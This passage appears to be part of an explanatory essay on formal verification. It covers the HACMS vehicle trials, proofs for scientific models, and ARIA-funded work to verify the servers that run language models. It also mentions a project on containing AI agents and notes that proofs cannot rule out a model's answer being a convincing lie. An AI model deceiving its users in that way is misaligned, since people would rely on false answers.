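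This order starts with systems whose surroundings are easiest to describe and for which there is some evidence from use. In an American military programme called HACMS, attackers tried for a long time to break into real vehicles that ran verified components, including seL4 on a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. This is evidence about the actual machines, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

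For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to change from correctness to consistency. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith suggested much the same for all program proofs. Ammann also expects trust to rest more and more on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proving, so part of the programme develops ways to show people the hidden assumptions and odd cases in a formal description. Another part seeks ways to assure a buyer or a regulator that a proof is about the system in question, which was Dickson's fifth difficulty. The thesis lists both as problems to work on, and the programme is funded only until the end of 2027.

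### Proving things about the computers that run AI

ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of them, Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland who want to build verified software for the servers that run language models. One graphics processor can handle many customers' questions, so a fault could let one customer see another's data, or let an attacker shut the service down for everyone. ARIA based its call for projects on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker examines the proofs.

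Claims that server software keeps one customer's information from another are promising to prove. People write the software, can say fairly precisely what one customer must not learn about another, and do not have to model anyone's beliefs. But the proof would need a model of the graphics processor, including its timing.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise recommends verifying the infrastructure used to train and run AI systems, and expects AI coding agents to make this affordable. But it goes too far when it calls such proofs guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure behave "exactly as intended". A proof about a server can show that each customer gets the answer the language model computed for them and that nobody else sees it, but it can't rule out that the answer is a convincing lie.
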